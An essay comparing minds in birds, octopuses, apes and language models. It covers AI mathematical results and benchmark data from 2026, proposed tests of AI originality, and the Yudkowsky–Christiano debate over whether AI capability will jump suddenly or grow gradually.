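Three papers in *Science* in 2025 compared the development of bird brains with that of other animals. In *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, Rueda-Alaña and colleagues traced where and when neurons form in chickens, mice and geckos. Birds and mammals have similar circuits for processing what they see and hear, but these circuits develop from different regions of the embryo and in a different order, so the researchers concluded that they evolved separately. The other two papers compared cell types, and both found that the neurons that inhibit others have stayed much the same since the common ancestor. The neurons that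 excite others have diverged to varying degrees, though some still resemble cells in the deep layers of the mammalian cortex.

This gives qualified support to multiple realisability. Complex thinking evolved at least twice, but it used some of the same ancient cell types and ended up with similar wiring, which could mean only a few kinds of circuit work well. No bird has gone further than apes in technology, so birds show only that ape-level problem-solving doesn't require an ape's brain.

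Octopuses are much more distantly related to humans. Their last common ancestor with vertebrates lived well over 500 million years ago and probably had a very simple nervous system. A common octopus has about 500 million neurons, most of them in its arms, which can do a lot without instructions from the central brain. *Defensive tool use in a coconut-carrying octopus* (Finn et al., 2009) describes octopuses in Indonesia that carry coconut shell halves across the sea floor and later assemble them into a shelter.

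But octopuses have almost no way to build on each other's discoveries. Many species live for only a year or two, and a mother typically dies at about the time her eggs hatch. Fiorito and Scotto reported in 1992 that octopuses tended to choose the same colour of ball they had watched a trained octopus attack. Even if octopuses can learn this way in a tank, they are mostly solitary and rarely get the chance. In terms of the earlier model, each young octopus watches about zero adults, so every skill that isn't innate is lost when its inventor dies. The absence of technology is therefore even weaker evidence about the octopus mind than about the chimpanzee mind.

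### How a language model differs from a brain

All of these animals think with neurons, whereas a *language model*, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, is a computer program with billions of parameters. Training on a huge amount of text adjusts the parameters a little at a time, so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next. Developers then train it further by rewarding good answers. An *agent* is a language model that can also act, for example by running programs or searching the web.

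The most important difference is in memory. A brain keeps changing throughout life, but a language model's parameters normally stay fixed once training ends, so it can use only what they hold and the text in front of it. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and head of Google DeepMind, said in February 2026 that models are "kind of frozen and put out into the world" (Observer, *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs*, 2026). heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO* quotes him comparing current AI to a goldfish, because AI can look something up without being changed by what it finds. An agent can get around this by writing notes and reading them later, much as people with damaged memories do. Engineers also rely on records for most of the information a factory needs.

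Models also learn from far more text than children do. According to an estimate from the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train models on small amounts of text, a child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 models on about 150,000 times that number, or 15 trillion *tokens* (words or pieces of words). The comparison makes children look somewhat more efficient than they are, because they also learn from sights, sounds and their own actions, but the difference in how the two learn is still large.

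A language model has no body, so it can design a kiln but needs people or robots to lay the bricks. That gap is narrowing. The AI company Anthropic reports in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that its newest models designed three working electronic devices from scratch and made substantial progress on tests of controlling robots.

### What the models do in late 2026

Mathematics provides the clearest examples, because a computer can check a proof line by line. One of the most striking results concerns 3-SAT, a standard problem in computer science. The task is to find true-or-false values for n variables that satisfy a list of conditions, each with at most three variables. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ steps. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that every method needs at least this many steps in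 the worst case, for some fixed c greater than zero:

2^(cn)

Hundreds of other results relied on the hypothesis. In October 2026, AI systems at Anthropic and its competitor OpenAI independently refuted it. Anthropic's algorithm needs roughly this many steps, where C is another constant:

2^(C × n × log log n / √(log n))

√(log n) grows faster than log log n, so the exponent per variable falls below any fixed positive c as n increases. According to Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026), Anthropic reports that an internal version of its model Claude found the core of the algorithm on 16 October without human input.

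The algorithm has no practical use. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, improved it but still estimates that it beats the best earlier methods only on problems with about 2^8,600,000,000 variables, far more than the roughly 2^266 atoms in the observable universe. But researchers valued the hypothesis for what it implied about the limits of computation, and they are now basing their work on a weaker one. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, propose assuming only that no method brings the exponent down to n^(1−ε), for any fixed ε above zero, which Anthropic's algorithm does not come close to doing.

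kv.by's *ИИ Claude заявил о решении очередной математической задачи* describes a proof of Valiant's conjecture, a 1979 problem about how hard certain algebraic calculations are. Claude is the proof's only named author, and the machine-checked version is about 73,000 lines long.

Research of this kind involves a lot of failure. Anthropic describes how a staff member who is not a mathematician asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the zeros of a function closely tied to prime numbers. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. When he asked it to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which ran thousands of numerical checks and reviewed one another's work. It produced a new lower bound related to the hypothesis. A proof of the hypothesis itself was found with AI in November 2026.

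Paid work is a broader test than mathematics, because the instructions are vaguer and no program can check the result. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives AI agents paid freelance projects that people had already completed, in fields such as design and data analysis. Human judges decide whether a client would find the agent's work at least as good as the human's. The best agent in the original study succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, which is still less than half. The index covers only work that can be done at a computer.

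### Failures that a child would not make

The same models make elementary mistakes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. In one, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and has to count those at the front with no steam rising from them. In another, it has to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

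The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also grouped the questions into families of four close variants and counted how often a model got all four right every time over repeated tries. On that measure, the same five models averaged 86%. Given several tries, they could solve practically every question, so they mostly had the ability but did not use it reliably. Vision accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across the test, and extra time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text.

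The researchers kept a question only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four tries, so the questions are not a fair sample of easy tasks. The results are good evidence of where models fail, but they exaggerate how often models fail at everyday tasks.

Language models also differ from brains in which abilities occur together. Almost anyone who can prove a new theorem can also count mugs, so we tend to assume that the harder ability includes the easier one. Apes and crows can do almost no mathematics, but they rely on their eyes to choose and handle tools. A language model can have the opposite combination, with strong mathematics and poor vision, so it might design a factory but misread a gauge in it.

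Unreliability, like fading memory, matters more in long tasks. If a worker gets each step right 99% of the time and nobody checks the work, a 100-step project succeeds only 37% of the time. Humans also make mistakes, which is why factories have inspectors. A model that can notice and fix its own errors needs much less than perfect reliability at each step.

### Whether the machines only borrow human culture

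*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) argues that it is a mistake to see large models as intelligent agents at all. It compares them to writing, libraries, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use what other people know. A market price summarises the knowledge of thousands of buyers and sellers, but nobody thinks the price is intelligent. Similarly, someone who asks a chatbot for a job application letter is drawing on the work of millions of earlier letter writers. Shalizi (2025), who co-wrote the paper, calls language models "not so much minds as a new form of information retrieval".

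Farrell and colleagues base their argument on a view of culture close to Boyd and Richerson's. Passing on knowledge is useful only if somebody produces it. Humans do so by acting on the world, forming new theories, revising them as evidence comes in and setting new goals. In their view, large models summarise the products of that process without taking part in it. They expect the models to be least accurate in situations that are rare in their training text or completely new, and they deny that larger models of the same design would become intelligent agents. They grant that an artificial system could in principle have the human abilities, since human brains do, but in March 2025 they thought all artificial systems were very far from having them. *AI as Social Technology*, a 2026 article by two of the four, maintains the main claim and calls it a category error to see large models as agents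 in the making.

If they are right, the success of language models tells us little about differently built minds, because the thinking that produced it was human. The effect of having a different mind is again confounded with the effect of having access to human knowledge. Chimpanzees and language models both have minds built differently from ours, but only language models have learned from a vast amount of human writing.

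But humans inherit their culture too, and Franklin's sailors died because they lacked the right one. If borrowed knowledge didn't count, hardly anything a person does would count as intelligent. Using borrowed knowledge also takes ability, and even Kanzi, who grew up among people, learned only a small part of what they knew. A mind that can take in human culture and apply it to a new client's project already has an ability that chimpanzees lack or have only weakly.

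The comparison with humans is limited, though. Individual humans borrow nearly everything, but humans as a species started with nothing and produced it all, which no AI system has done. The objection is therefore much stronger against the claim that machines could have developed technology alone than against the claim that they can work with existing technology. Evidence that machines can add to what they inherited would count most against the objection.

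### Results that were not in the library

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is evidence of this kind. No text that Claude had read contained the proof, and most researchers in the field had assumed that the hypothesis was true. Majdoddin examined whether the method was just an existing one in another form. The algorithm turns the 3-SAT conditions into a network of tables in which each table is linked to all the others. It then rewrites one hard sum over the network as a combination of easier ones, merges groups of tables and repeats the process. With up to three tables, Claude's approach adds nothing to the two standard families of methods for such sums. With four tables, where each link can take N values, every method in either family needs at least N⁴ steps, but a version of Claude's approach needs only about N^3.93.

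Many discoveries depart less from existing ideas. *The 3-Uniform Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (2026) describes a faster way to search a list of triples for four items, any three of which form a triple on the list. The researchers found two proofs, both with AI, and suggest that the combinations of techniques in them may have been hard for people to find. In Derex's account, much of human technology also came from combining existing ideas.

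Some impressive results better fit Farrell and colleagues' comparison of AI to a library. Anthropic reports that a team of AI agents wrote a machine-checkable version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in just under two weeks. That took skill, but the agents closely followed the proof Andrew Wiles had found in the 1990s.

Farrell and colleagues could accept all of this, because they wrote in 2025 that large models might find patterns in human knowledge that no individual could see. They could still class a very productive model as a kind of library rather than an agent. But proving a theorem involves more than finding a pattern in old texts. Claude tried hundreds of ideas, tested them against calculations and dropped the ones that failed. In doing so, it revised its theories in the light of evidence, an ability that Farrell and colleagues reserved for intelligent agents.

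Setting goals is a better place to draw the line between people and AI. People chose these problems, and Impagliazzo and Paturi had stated theirs 27 years earlier. Majdoddin chose the questions for his own paper and decided on every statement in it, while Claude searched the literature, developed the proofs and drafted the text. Hassabis thinks that asking the right question separates great scientists from good ones. Impagliazzo is less sure that this division of labour will last. In The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), he expects AI to do most of the solving and people to do the checking and explaining, "until next year, when AI progresses further".

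### Learning without human examples

Some systems have learned without any human examples. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, a program that started with only the rules of the board game Go and at first played at random. It played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, then won 100 games out of 100 against an earlier program that had learned partly from human games and had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. During training, it rediscovered standard opening sequences that people had worked out over centuries and found new ones.

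In Go, at least, a differently built mind can do better than humans without learning from human culture. A single program with enough thinking time made up for the lack of a long cultural history, as the lone players did in Derex's totem pole game. But Go is unusually well suited to learning alone, because the rules never change, a practice game takes almost no time or materials, and the program always learns for certain who won. By contrast, someone trying to invent the kiln has to wait for clay to dry, pay for the wood and guess why the bricks burst.

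Mathematics is like Go in that a proof checker can determine exactly whether a proof is valid, but someone has to decide which statements are worth proving. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero (2025) to solve mathematical problems by trial and error, without showing it any worked solutions at that stage. DeepSeek had already trained the model on a large amount of human text, so unlike AlphaGo Zero, it did not start from nothing.

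### A model that stops in 1911

Hassabis has proposed a test of whether an AI system can go beyond the human knowledge it learned from. According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, he would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as Einstein did in 1915. Hassabis would count success as artificial general intelligence, by which he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. In February 2026 he thought that was five to eight years away. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that later that year he expected it within two to three years.

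The test is fair in a way that most comparisons in this debate are not, because the machine would start with the same knowledge as Einstein. By 1911, physicists had special relativity and the idea of spacetime, and mathematicians had the geometry of curved spaces. Einstein had already argued that gravity should bend light, and astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit shifted slightly more than Newton's theory predicted. Physicists still lacked the idea that matter curves spacetime, and equations describing how. In Derex's terms, developing these took more than refining a known tool.

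A modern model can't take the test, because its training data includes many accounts of general relativity. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes that telling a current model to behave as if its knowledge stopped at an earlier date does not reliably remove knowledge from after that date, especially when that knowledge bears only indirectly on the question. Several groups have therefore trained models from scratch on old texts. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) presents one of these models, TypewriterLM, and compares it with others.

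| Model | Text ends in | Parameters | Problem for the 1911 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.2 billion | Too early for special relativity (1905) |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 340 million | Too early for special relativity |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | Too early for special relativity |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | Einstein and Marcel Grossmann published an outline of the new theory in 1913 |
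| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | General relativity was already well known |

None of these has the right cutoff, and keeping later knowledge out takes care. Talkie's developers used older software to convert scanned pages into text, because modern AI systems can insert present-day facts as they transcribe. One rough check is to compare how well a model predicts text from before and after its cutoff. TypewriterLM's error, measured in bits per byte, is about 30% higher on later text. We would expect a rise if little later text got in, although differences in style and subject between periods could also raise the error.

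The small amount of training text is a bigger problem. Talkie learned from 260 billion tokens, less than 2% of what Llama 3.1 learned from, and the supply of text from before 1911 is smaller still. If a model of this kind failed, the reason might be too little training text, since present designs need much more text than a person does. Researchers could try to compensate by training it further with problems or feedback from modern models, but they would risk passing on the knowledge they had tried to keep out.

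Passing the test would be strong evidence that a machine can do more than recombine what it was given. Failure would be hard to interpret, even if the machine had unlimited text, because well over a billion people were alive in 1911, including excellent physicists with access to the same journals, and almost none of them would have passed either.

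## Whether the rise of humans predicts a sudden jump in machines

A machine that can pass the 1911 test could arrive after a long series of slightly weaker ones, or soon after machines that failed completely. People who expect a sudden jump often point to human evolution. Human brains are only three to four times the size of chimpanzee brains, yet humans have far more power over the world. By the same reasoning, a modest change to an AI system might have vast effects.

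Researchers dispute whether size explains human ability, but the argument that machines will make a sudden jump doesn't depend on the answer. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a transcript of a debate between the two, Yudkowsky argues from genes instead. He says natural selection adds a few genes at a time to animals that already do well. If that was enough to turn an ape into a human, he argues, some small changes to the design of a mind must bring ability in many fields at once.

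The version based on size is easier to test, because developers often enlarge their systems by more than the 3.3-fold difference between chimpanzee and human brains. As Pope (2023) notes in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, OpenAI predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing power. That range covers about six to eight successive 3.3-fold increases, and OpenAI saw no unexpected jump in those aspects. More capacity therefore doesn't always bring a sudden gain, though it still might at some point.

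### What evolution selected for

Christiano accepts that humans rose quickly but attributes this to what evolution was selecting for. In *Takeoff Speeds*, he argues that technology, science and the accumulation of culture had little to do with how many young a chimpanzee raised. Simple changes might have made chimpanzees much better at all three, but selection did not favour those changes. Selection also acts mainly on individuals, who gain little from passing on knowledge, though their group may gain a lot. AI developers, by contrast, select for usefulness throughout. If a change makes a system more useful, they will tend to adopt it as soon as they can, so usefulness should grow fairly smoothly.

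He turned this into a forecast that world output will double within a four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Growth of 5%, 15%, 25% and 35% in successive years would be enough for the four-year doubling. This takeoff is gradual only next to Yudkowsky's, since it requires average growth of 19% a year, compared with about 3% now.

Christiano also argues that the gap between chimpanzees and humans can change our minds only so much. Suppose that intelligence does improve smoothly under steady selection. There is still some chance, q, that evolution would produce a gap like ours because it was selecting for other things. By the usual rule for updating probabilities:

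new odds of jumps ≤ old odds × 1/q

Someone who starts out 25% confident that intelligence improves in jumps should become no more than 40% confident if q is 0.5, but could become 87% confident if q is 0.05. The strength of the argument therefore depends on how likely Christiano's explanation is. Yudkowsky replies that explanations devised to excuse the few contrary cases are often unlikely to begin with.

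Yudkowsky concedes that progress should look at least somewhat different when developers select for general ability. But he points out that evolution selected humans for things like chipping handaxes and outwitting one another, and the same brains turned out to be able to build nuclear power stations. He also denies that a system with 95% of the necessary parts must have even 10% of the effect. A year before Bitcoin, no cryptocurrency with nearly all of its ideas handled a tenth as many transactions. A nuclear chain reaction dies out if each neutron leads to 0.999 more on average but keeps growing if it leads to 1.001, much like the groups of animals whose gains fall just short of their losses or just exceed them.

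These examples show that smooth changes in a design can have abrupt effects, but not how often that happens or whether it will happen in AI development. For minds, the main evidence is still a single case, the rise of humans, which Christiano explains differently.

### Why other animals lack advanced culture

The AI researcher Richard Ngo examined Christiano's argument in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (Ngo, 2020). He gave a 50% chance that simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture. He considered three explanations for why no other species has advanced cultural skills such as language and teaching, and estimated how likely each was to be the most important.

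| Explanation | Ngo's credence | What it suggests about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural skills are not very useful without near-human general and social skills | 40% | Usefulness could rise abruptly once systems have the other skills |
| Selection does not directly favour cultural skills | 45% | Progress could be smoother if developers select for the right skills |
| Cultural skills are too complex for such animals to acquire | 15% | Some skills could come quickly once systems have the prerequisites |

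Ngo supports the first explanation with Lewis and Laland's simulations, in which slightly more accurate copying makes skills last much longer. The second explanation fits Christiano's argument. Language is useless to a speaker without a listener, and the listener needs a reason to trust the speaker. But Ngo notes that altruistic behaviour faced similar obstacles and evolved anyway, perhaps first among relatives. For the third, he suggests that infants may be able to learn language only because evolution had already given humans other mental skills.

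The explanations that favour a sudden jump add up to 55%, only slightly more than half, and Ngo calls the numbers very rough. The first two explanations also overlap, because in Boyd and Richerson's model, natural selection does not favour learning by watching until enough animals have a skill worth copying. This problem doesn't arise for a language model, because it can learn from human writing from the start.

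Ngo asked in the comments under his post what would happen if people bred monkeys for as long as it took, always choosing those that seemed to be making the most progress towards a technological civilisation. Christiano's argument implies that these monkeys would progress much more smoothly than human ancestors did, but Ngo leaned slightly towards expecting a similar jump.

The AI researcher Rohin Shah sided with Christiano, provided that the breeders could reward early signs of intelligence or culture. If they instead tested only for metalworking, every monkey would score zero for a very long time, and the breeders would be choosing at random. AI developers are in a better position because they have many tests that a system can partly pass.

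Shah's main objection was to Ngo's question of whether evolution had overlooked culture. He said the important point was that evolution selected for offspring, not how cleverly it did so. He compared this to a physicist who finally takes up abstract algebra and learns it fast because of years spent on physics. The physicist's ability jumps in algebra but not in physics. By this reasoning, even clumsy developers should see smooth progress in usefulness if they select for it.

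Ngo replied that culture eventually helps a species so much that we could equally describe evolution as pursuing reproductive success badly. Shah asked whether a monkey with slightly more culture than the others would have more young. On Boyd and Richerson's account, the first few such monkeys usually would not, which supports Shah. But his algebra example also allows an ability that nobody is selecting for to jump while overall usefulness rises smoothly. If that ability were dangerous, the smooth rise in usefulness would offer little reassurance.

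### What developers might overlook

Christiano's argument also depends on developers continuing to find the simple changes that matter, and Ngo put the chance that they would continually pursue all of them at only 30%. AI researchers once neglected neural networks, the technology behind today's models, after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a critical book about an early form of them. Ngo also doubts that anyone who had never seen cultural learning would have predicted how much it could do for chimpanzees.

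A delay in finding a key idea can make the eventual jump larger, because computing power keeps growing. If more computing power can make up for the missing idea, progress stays smooth. But if a system needs the idea to use that power well, finding it ten years late means applying it to far more computing power. Ngo thought AI research was moving towards the second situation.

Developers may also select for the wrong thing. They can easily score a mathematical answer or a computer program, but not good judgement over several years, so they may train for what they can score and hope that the rest follows. Their target would then be only loosely related to usefulness, just as reproductive success was only loosely related to the ability to develop technology. However, a half-finished AI system can still be useful because people can do the parts of a job that it does badly, whereas an animal has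 to manage everything it needs to survive.

### What each generation used to lose

Pope gives a different reason to doubt the comparison. Animals learn throughout their lives, but in most species they pass on their genes and almost nothing of what they learned. He supposes that a brain adjusts itself twice a second, or about 1.2 billion times in 20 years. If human culture keeps one ten-thousandth of those adjustments, it passes on more than 100,000 per generation, while natural selection makes one.

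The comparison is only illustrative, because an adjustment in a brain and a generation of selection may not contain the same amount of information. Chimpanzees also pass on some of what they learn, so human ancestors went from keeping a little to keeping enough to build on. But Pope's explanation does not require individual minds to have improved suddenly. Brains had long been learning much faster than genes could change, and culture began to preserve more of what they learned.

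Pope thinks that AI training has no comparable waste to recover. Developers put most of their computing power into one large model instead of training millions of small ones and deleting them. They do usually train each new model from scratch, but reusing the work that went into earlier ones would save little. If each model takes g times as much computing power as the last, all the earlier models together took this fraction of the newest one's total:

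1/(g − 1)

The fraction is 11% if g is 10, and 33% if g is 4. Neither is anything like the gain that culture brought.

Pope still thinks a fast takeoff is possible, because AI systems could speed up AI research or gather their own training data, for example by running biology experiments. He expects both to be less abrupt than the rise of human culture. He thinks we should judge them by evidence from AI, because human evolution involved neither.

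One answer to Pope is that what one copy of a language model works out on a job after training is still usually lost unless somebody records it. In this respect, AI systems are more like animals without culture than like humans. A million copies working for a day have about 2,700 years of experience between them. If developers found a reliable way to merge what all the copies learn, abilities could improve quickly without a larger model. Computers can also copy parameters exactly, so a skill that one copy had learned could reach the others without loss.

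The size of the jump would depend on how much useful learning is now lost. Some is already kept, because agents take notes and developers train new models on the output of earlier ones. There is also less to keep than the number of copies suggests, since a million copies answering similar questions learn much less than one person would in 2,700 years of varied work. Better memory could therefore produce a jump that Pope's argument about training does not rule out, but there is no particular reason to expect one as large as his figure for culture.

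### The record through 2026

Christiano's forecast about the economy is still undecided. World output still grows by a few per cent a year, so it has not doubled in either four years or one. This fits Yudkowsky's expectation that growth would stay on trend until very late because regulation and slow adoption would hold AI back, but it also fits the years before a gradual takeoff. If AI far beyond human ability arrives within two or three years, there will be little time for a four-year doubling to come first.

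Revenue is a more direct measure of usefulness. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025. When he wrote in 2026, it was growing 8 times a year, though a few good months can easily distort a rate like that. The figures support Christiano on one point, because customers are paying a lot for AI systems that still fail at many jobs. Yudkowsky had compared partly general systems to chimpanzees, which are nearly useless for human work.

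Test scores are harder to assign to either side. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress has sped up on three of four measures. The best fit is a pair of straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering. Scores for reasoning models jumped once, then rose two to three times as fast as those for ordinary models. Yudkowsky could call this a small change in design that brought a sudden gain in ability. Christiano could answer that developers were looking for such a change, and that the jump was tiny compared with the gap between chimpanzees and humans.

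One of those measures comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. It estimates the length of task at which a model fails half the time, measured by how long a person needs to do the task. *METR Time Horizons* reports that this length was growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It forecast that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027.

### Faster progress at Anthropic

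The best evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, a small team studied internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's index of test scores, the rate was 1.9 times as high as in the earlier period, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

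METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI assistance. Human researchers still direct the work and use the models mainly as assistants. In informal polls, staff who used the newest model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, but METR treats this as very weak evidence. A person who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait for an experiment to finish.

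Lorica notes that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the tests are analysed, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from other companies. The index also favours tasks that are easy to check, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. Outsiders cannot resolve these doubts because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the released models alone could be read as one step up followed by progress at the old rate. The unreleased models make that reading much harder to defend.

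Christiano and Yudkowsky can both accept METR's finding. Christiano predicted that AI would be mediocre at improving AI before it was great at it, and an assistant that doubles the pace of research fits that description. Yudkowsky also expected a mediocre stage, but thought it would last perhaps a month, or even an hour. Pope, too, had named the feedback loop of AI improving AI as a possible route to a fast takeoff, and objected only to predicting one from human evolution.

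They disagree about what happens next, which depends on how much harder each further speedup is to achieve. Suppose the first doubling of research speed took two years' worth of progress at the old pace. The table uses this made-up figure and treats speed as constant between doublings.

| Progress needed for each further doubling | From 2 to 4 times the old speed | From 4 to 8 times | From 8 to 16 times |
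|---|---|---|---|
| The same as for the last | 12 months | 6 months | 3 months |
| Twice as much | 24 months | 24 months | 24 months |
| Three times as much | 36 months | 54 months | 81 months |

The first row leads to a takeoff like Yudkowsky's, and in the third the acceleration gradually fades. A single doubling is consistent with all three rows. METR saw no clear bottleneck to progress over the next 12 months, but it is not confident about this because its view changed several times during the investigation. The time taken by the next doubling would be better evidence than anything in the history of apes, if researchers can still measure it. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure.

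## Whether a machine could surpass humans as humans surpass chimpanzees

AI may never surpass humans by as much as humans surpass chimpanzees, however fast it improves. The strongest reason for doubt is that humans may owe their position to an advance that can happen only once, such as acquiring language. If so, machines that start with human language and science could not repeat that advance above the human level.

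A machine could surpass humans by having thoughts that no human can form, or by having far more power. Humans surpass chimpanzees in power and perhaps in kinds of thought, so the comparison makes it easy to confuse the two. The argument that humans' gain over chimpanzees can't be repeated gives much more reason to doubt that machines could have thoughts we can't understand than to doubt that they could have overwhelming power.

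### Steps from zero to one

Vinding calls language and cumulative technology "zero-to-one" differences. Chimpanzees have no physics, while humans can predict the motions of the planets very accurately. A machine might improve those predictions a little, but humans have already taken the step from no physics to some. Similarly, humans once got energy only from food and now harvest hundreds of quintillions of joules a year. Machines could raise that figure, but humans are already raising it without becoming a different species.

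Vinding also quotes two writers who doubt that future minds will be incomprehensible to us. Hanson argues that goldfish fail to understand humans because they cannot think abstractly at all, whereas humans have general sciences of the mind. The technology writer Ramez Naam imagines a solar system rebuilt as a computer. He argues that people can already calculate how much computing it could do before its star died, whereas chimpanzees cannot analyze human politics in any comparable way.

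Someone can know the limits of a system without knowing what it will do. Anyone who knows the rules of chess can be sure that a computer won't move a bishop like a knight, and still have no idea how it will win. Yudkowsky gives a similar example in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). A person in 1517 who saw the design of an air conditioner could not have recognised it as a way to cool a house, because nobody yet knew how pressure affects the temperature of a gas. Somebody could have taught that person the missing physics, though, which a chimpanzee could not have learned. The example therefore supports Yudkowsky's view that people may be unable to predict what a more intelligent system will do, but also Vinding's view that they could understand it if it were explained to them.

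Chimpanzees may have weak forms of the abilities that distinguish humans. Apes taught by people make some use of symbols, and wild ones use sets of tools. If human ancestors also had weak forms of these abilities, which strengthened until they crossed a threshold, the change was less all-or-nothing, and a similar step beyond humans is harder to rule out.

Miles, in *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets* (2024), argues for a biological version of the one-time gain. In his account, language let people live in groups held together by culture, and natural selection then stopped making them cleverer, so no species anywhere should evolve far beyond human intelligence. This conflicts with Henrich's account, in which culture makes a good learner more likely to have surviving children. Even if Miles is right, his limit applies only to natural selection, and AI developers can go on selecting for ability.

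### How much of the range humans cover

Vinding's other argument uses chess, where players have Elo ratings based on their results. If one player's rating is d points higher than another's, the weaker player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a win, is:

1/(1 + 10^(d/400))

A beginner at chess has a rating of about 300. Magnus Carlsen reached the highest human rating, 2,882, and Vinding cites estimates that a perfect player would have about 3,600. On these figures, human players span nearly four-fifths of the range from beginner to perfect play. Vinding adds that computers needed more than four decades, and a million times more computing power, to go from beating a novice to beating the world champion.

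The ceiling of 3,600 looks too low. Schüle (2026), in *CEGT*, gives the program Stockfish 18 a rating of 3,612 at ordinary chess. The Stockfish team has since released version 19, which gained up to 44 points in tests against version 18. *Sindarov Rises To No. 5, Erdogmus Becomes Youngest-Ever 2700* (2026) lists Carlsen as still the top-rated human in May 2026, with 2,840 points.

Nobody can say exactly how far the engines are above Carlsen, because they earn these ratings against one another and each list has its own scale. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) gives Stockfish 18 a rating of 3,829 in one variant with shuffled starting positions and 4,093 in another. Its three ratings therefore span nearly 500 points, more than half the gap Vinding estimated between Carlsen and perfect play.

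Draws also make the top of the scale look shorter. Strong engines can draw with even stronger ones, so large differences in skill may produce small differences in rating. Schröder's *Diary STC rating list* reports 27,000 games between a January 2026 version of Stockfish and other engines. Stockfish won 8,937, drew 16,705 and lost 1,358. Its score of 64% corresponds to a lead of about 100 rating points. Without the draws, the lead would be about 327.

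Vinding is still right that human chess players differ enormously, but most of that range lies between people who have just learned the rules and people who have studied for decades, so it largely reflects training. The remaining gap between the best humans and perfect play can also decide almost every game. On Vinding's figures, Carlsen would expect to score about 1.6% against a perfect player. Vinding acknowledges that chess is a limited game, and in science nobody has even a rough estimate of what the equivalent of perfect play would be.

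### Universal minds

The physicist David Deutsch gives a more general reason to doubt that a machine could surpass humans as humans surpass chimpanzees. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he calls people universal explainers, meaning that they can come to understand anything that can be explained. A machine might think faster or remember more, but people can extend their memory and speed with paper and computers.

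Yudkowsky discusses Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder* (2002), in which a theorem shows that any mind that reaches the human level can think about anything thinkable. This idea is modeled on computing, where a universal computer can run any program that any other ordinary computer can run, given enough time and memory. Better computers are therefore only faster or larger.

Universality in this sense is too easy to achieve to support such a theorem. In Yudkowsky's example, an immortal human with a paper tape could simulate von Neumann by hand without understanding linear algebra. He adds that an immortal mouse would, in principle, be universal in the same sense. If this were enough to understand everything, mice would be universal explainers too.

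Understanding an idea means having it in one's own mind, where it can guide other thoughts. Someone who understands linear algebra can notice that a new problem is really about vectors, guess roughly what the answer will be, and see when a calculation has gone wrong. The person with the tape can do none of this, because they have only the next rule to follow. If the simulated von Neumann made a discovery, they would copy it out without being able to judge it or think of a use for it.

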